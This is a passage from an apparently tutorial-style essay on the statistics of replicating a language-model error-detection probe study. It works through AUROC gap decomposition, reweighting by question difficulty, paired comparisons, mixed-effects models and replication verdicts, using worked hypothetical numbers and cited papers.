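The invented dataset is much smaller, so the failure rate is uncertain. The 95% interval for the original AUROC runs from 0.61 to 0.69. With the original probe, true AUROCs in that interval correspond to failure rates from about 43% down to 8%. More draws would not narrow the range of failure rates because they all reuse the same 300 errors.

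A high failure rate shows only that the first replication could easily have missed the signal, not that the new model has it.

### Splitting the gap into parts

Suppose the larger replication gives an AUROC of 0.59. Half the questions in each test set are easy and half are hard, but the share of errors made on hard questions differs between the models.

| | Original model | New model |
|---|---|---|
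| Errors on easy questions | 120 of 500 | 30 of 1,875 |
| Errors on hard questions | 180 of 500 | 270 of 1,875 |
| AUROC on easy questions | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| AUROC on hard questions | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| AUROC with the model's own mix of errors | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| AUROC with the original model's mix (40% easy) | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| AUROC with the new model's mix (10% easy) | 0.605 | 0.59 |

Both probes work better on easy questions, and the new model makes few errors on those. Reweighting its errors to match the original model's mix of easy and hard questions raises its probe's AUROC from 0.59 to 0.62.

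The researcher also tests the second team's small probe on the 3,750 new questions, and it scores 0.57. There are now five scores. Let O be the original score (0.65), R₁ the first replication (0.56), R₂ the small probe on the large test set (0.57), R₃ the fully trained probe (0.59) and R₄ that probe's score after reweighting (0.62). Then

O − R₁ = (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) + (R₄ − R₃) + (O − R₄)

0.09 = 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.03

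The four terms are chance variation in the first test sample, the shortage of training data, the mix of errors, and a remainder. The equation holds for any five numbers because the intermediate scores cancel, so it only organises the comparison. Each label is accurate only to the extent that its step isolated that factor.

Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, use a similar identity to split the gap between an original behavioural science experiment and its replication into sampling variability, differences in participants' measured characteristics, differences in intermediate responses to the treatment, and a residual. They reweight the replication's participants to resemble the original's and measure how much of the gap disappears. The measured differences explained little of the gap in the experiments they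 examined, sometimes because the data were too noisy and sometimes because unmeasured factors seemed to matter. The remainder in a probing study can likewise include unmeasured differences between questions.

The size of each term depends on the order in which the researcher equalises the factors. Applying the new model's mix of errors to the original model lowers the original's result from 0.65 to 0.605. In this order, the mix of errors accounts for 0.045 of the gap and only 0.015 remains.

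| Mix of errors applied to both models | Due to the mix | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's (40% easy) | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| New model's (10% easy) | 0.045 | 0.015 |

The two answers differ because the original probe's AUROC is 0.15 higher on easy questions than on hard ones, while the new probe's is only 0.10 higher. Multiplying this 0.05 gap by the 30-point difference in the mix of easy and hard questions gives 0.015, the amount that moves from one term to the other. The estimated effect of training set size also depends on which probe is used to measure it. Cutting the original probe's training set lowered its AUROC by 0.04, while enlarging the new probe's training set raised its AUROC by only 0.02.

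Neither order is uniquely correct. Jin and colleagues always adjust the replication towards the original because they want to know whether a better replication would have recovered the original finding. Their method also requires overlap, so every kind of case in the original must occur in the replication. A researcher with no reason to prefer one direction can report both, or average each term over all orders.

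Sampling error matters more than order here. If the two test sets are independent, the 95% interval for the remainder of 0.03 runs from about −0.03 to 0.09. This interval includes zero, so there is not yet good evidence that the models themselves differ. Narrowing it to plus or minus 0.03 would take more than four times as many questions for both models.

The same analysis is worth doing when two scores agree. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated applying a medical prediction model to new groups of patients. When the patients were more alike, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88 even though the predictors worked as well as before. When the predictors were weaker but the patients varied more, the AUROC stayed at 0.92. Equal AUROCs on two language models could similarly hide a difference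 between them.

### Comparing the models on shared questions

Difficulty groups are coarse, so the researcher also runs the new model on the original 1,000 questions. The new model gets about 80 wrong. Suppose the original model also got 60 of those wrong. Then both models are right on 680 questions, and only one is right on 260.

If the comparison is restricted to the 740 questions where the two models agree, both probes are evaluated on the same questions with the same labels, so the standard paired tests for AUROCs are valid. But these questions include only 60 errors, so the difference in AUROC between the probes has a standard error of about 0.04, assuming the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5. The comparison therefore has 80% power only for differences of about 0.10 or more. It also leaves out every question on which the models behave differently, where information specific to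 one model is most likely to appear.

A stricter comparison uses matched questions, which one model answers correctly in some samples and wrongly in others. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison early in a model's reasoning. Hidden states added little to a baseline that included question difficulty when the probe compared answers to different questions, but they still helped distinguish two answers to the same question. This comparison can't test a probe that reads the prompt's last token, because that token's hidden state is the same for every sampled answer.

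### From two models to an architecture

Even a clear remainder would show only that these two trained models differ. To attribute the difference to architecture, the researcher needs several models or training runs of each kind. A mixed-effects model can then analyse all the probe scores together. Let sᵢₘ be the score that model m's probe gives question i, rescaled so that scores within each class have a standard deviation of 1. Then

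sᵢₘ = β₀ + β₁eᵢₘ + β₂aₘ + β₃eᵢₘaₘ + qᵢ + uₘ + vₘeᵢₘ + εᵢₘ

Here eᵢₘ is 1 if the model got the question wrong and 0 otherwise, and aₘ is 1 for the new architecture and 0 for the old one. The coefficient β₁ is how much higher the probe's scores are for errors than for correct answers in the old architecture, and β₃ is how much this signal changes in the new one. If the scores are roughly normal, an AUROC of 0.65 corresponds to a signal of 0.54 and an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.32, so β₃ would be −0.22.

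The other terms are random effects, which the statistical model treats as draws from a wider population. The term qᵢ accounts for questions that get high scores from every probe, and uₘ accounts for language models whose probes give higher scores overall. The term vₘ lets the strength of the signal vary between language models of the same architecture. Without it, the analysis would treat thousands of questions as independent tests of the architecture.

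In lme4, a package for the statistical language R, the formula is `score ~ error * architecture + error * difficulty + (1 | question) + (1 + error | model)`. The difficulty term lets the signal be stronger on easy questions than on hard ones.

With one model of each architecture, vₘ and β₃ cannot be separated, because any difference in the signal could come from either. *DEPART* (2026), which compared seven models across benchmarks and languages, left out the three-way interaction for the same reason, as it had only one observation for each combination.

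*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) instead treats each language model as a fixed effect, which is right for ranking particular models. In a comparison of six models on 1,497 questions, the standard error for the difference between two models was 0.0157 with a random effect for subject alone. Adding a random effect for individual questions lowered it to 0.0130.

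*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends paired comparisons partly because paired comparisons base the inference on many questions instead of a few models. This helps with claims about those models, but not with claims about an architecture.

Mixed-effects software can also miss real variation without reporting an error. Mandujano Reyes found that lme4 sometimes estimated the variation between groups of questions as exactly zero, even though the simulated data contained such variation. With only two or three models per architecture, lme4 could miss the variation between models in the same way, and the analysis would then overstate the evidence. A simple check is to compute one AUROC per model and compare the averages between architectures.

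Small numbers of runs also limit what any test can show. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) preregistered a signed-rank test on five paired training seeds in each of nine training conditions. The smallest possible p-value with five pairs, reached when all five differ in the same direction, is 0.03 in a one-sided test and 0.06 in a two-sided one. The two-sided test needs at least six pairs to reach significance at the 5% level.

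### Costs and objections

The full design uses 7,500 questions on the new model, half for training and half for testing, and many question sets are smaller than that. Asking only hard questions would reduce the number needed, but it would change the estimand, because 40% of the original model's errors were on easy questions. The new model gets 14.4% of hard questions wrong, so collecting 300 errors would take about 2,100 test questions instead of 3,750.

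A precise comparison on the original model's mix requires more easy questions. The new model's 30 easy errors count for 40% of its reweighted score and contribute nearly 80% of its variance. Raising them to 120, the number in the original, would take 7,500 easy questions. Comparing the models on the new model's mix takes far fewer questions, because the original model gets 36% of hard questions wrong, so 750 questions would yield 270 hard errors. The researcher should choose the mix in the plan, since the two mixes can lead to different results.

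Sampling several answers per question produces more errors from the same set of questions, but errors on the same question are not independent. In an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, where question difficulty is uniformly distributed, sampling a second answer to each question reduces the variance of a model's average accuracy by a third. More answers can reduce it by at most two-thirds in that example.

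If the second team had matched each of its 24 errors with one correct answer of similar difficulty, it would have discarded 252 of its 300 questions and raised the null standard deviation from 0.062 to 0.084. Weighting, or comparing each error with every correct answer in its difficulty group, uses far more of the data.

### From results to verdicts

*Replication Studies* suggests testing both whether the replication's effect differs from zero and whether it differs from the original effect. It warns that many replications are inconclusive under this approach, because the second test has little power when the original study was small. Adding the smallest effect that matters as a criterion gives four possible verdicts. The researcher first checks the positive controls. If they failed, the result is inconclusive whatever the score. Otherwise, the researcher takes the verdict from the first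 row of the table that fits.

| Result | Verdict | Example (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole interval is below 0.60 | Bounded absence: any signal is too weak to matter | 0.53 with 300 errors (0.50–0.56) |
| Above chance and significantly below the original | Smaller | 0.59 with 300 errors (0.56–0.62) |
| Above chance and not significantly different from the original | Replicated | 0.64 with 300 errors (0.61–0.67) |
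| Anything else | Inconclusive | 0.56 with 24 errors (0.46–0.66) |

The first row applies even if the score is significantly above chance. *Replication Studies* describes a psychology experiment whose original effect was 3.01 standard deviations. A replication by many laboratories found an effect of 0.06, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.12. This smaller effect was statistically significant, but the replicators considered it too small to matter because detecting it reliably would take 4,362 participants in each group.

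"Replicated" means only that the signal is present. Claiming that it is equally strong in both models requires an equivalence test on the difference in strength.

The second team's result was inconclusive and should not have been reported as a failure. In the larger replication, the AUROC is 0.59 with the new model's own mix of errors, and the verdict is "smaller". With the original model's mix, which the researcher chose in advance, the AUROC is 0.62 (90% interval 0.58 to 0.66) and the verdict is "replicated". Someone who plans to monitor the new model should still expect 0.59, because the probe will have to detect the errors that model makes.
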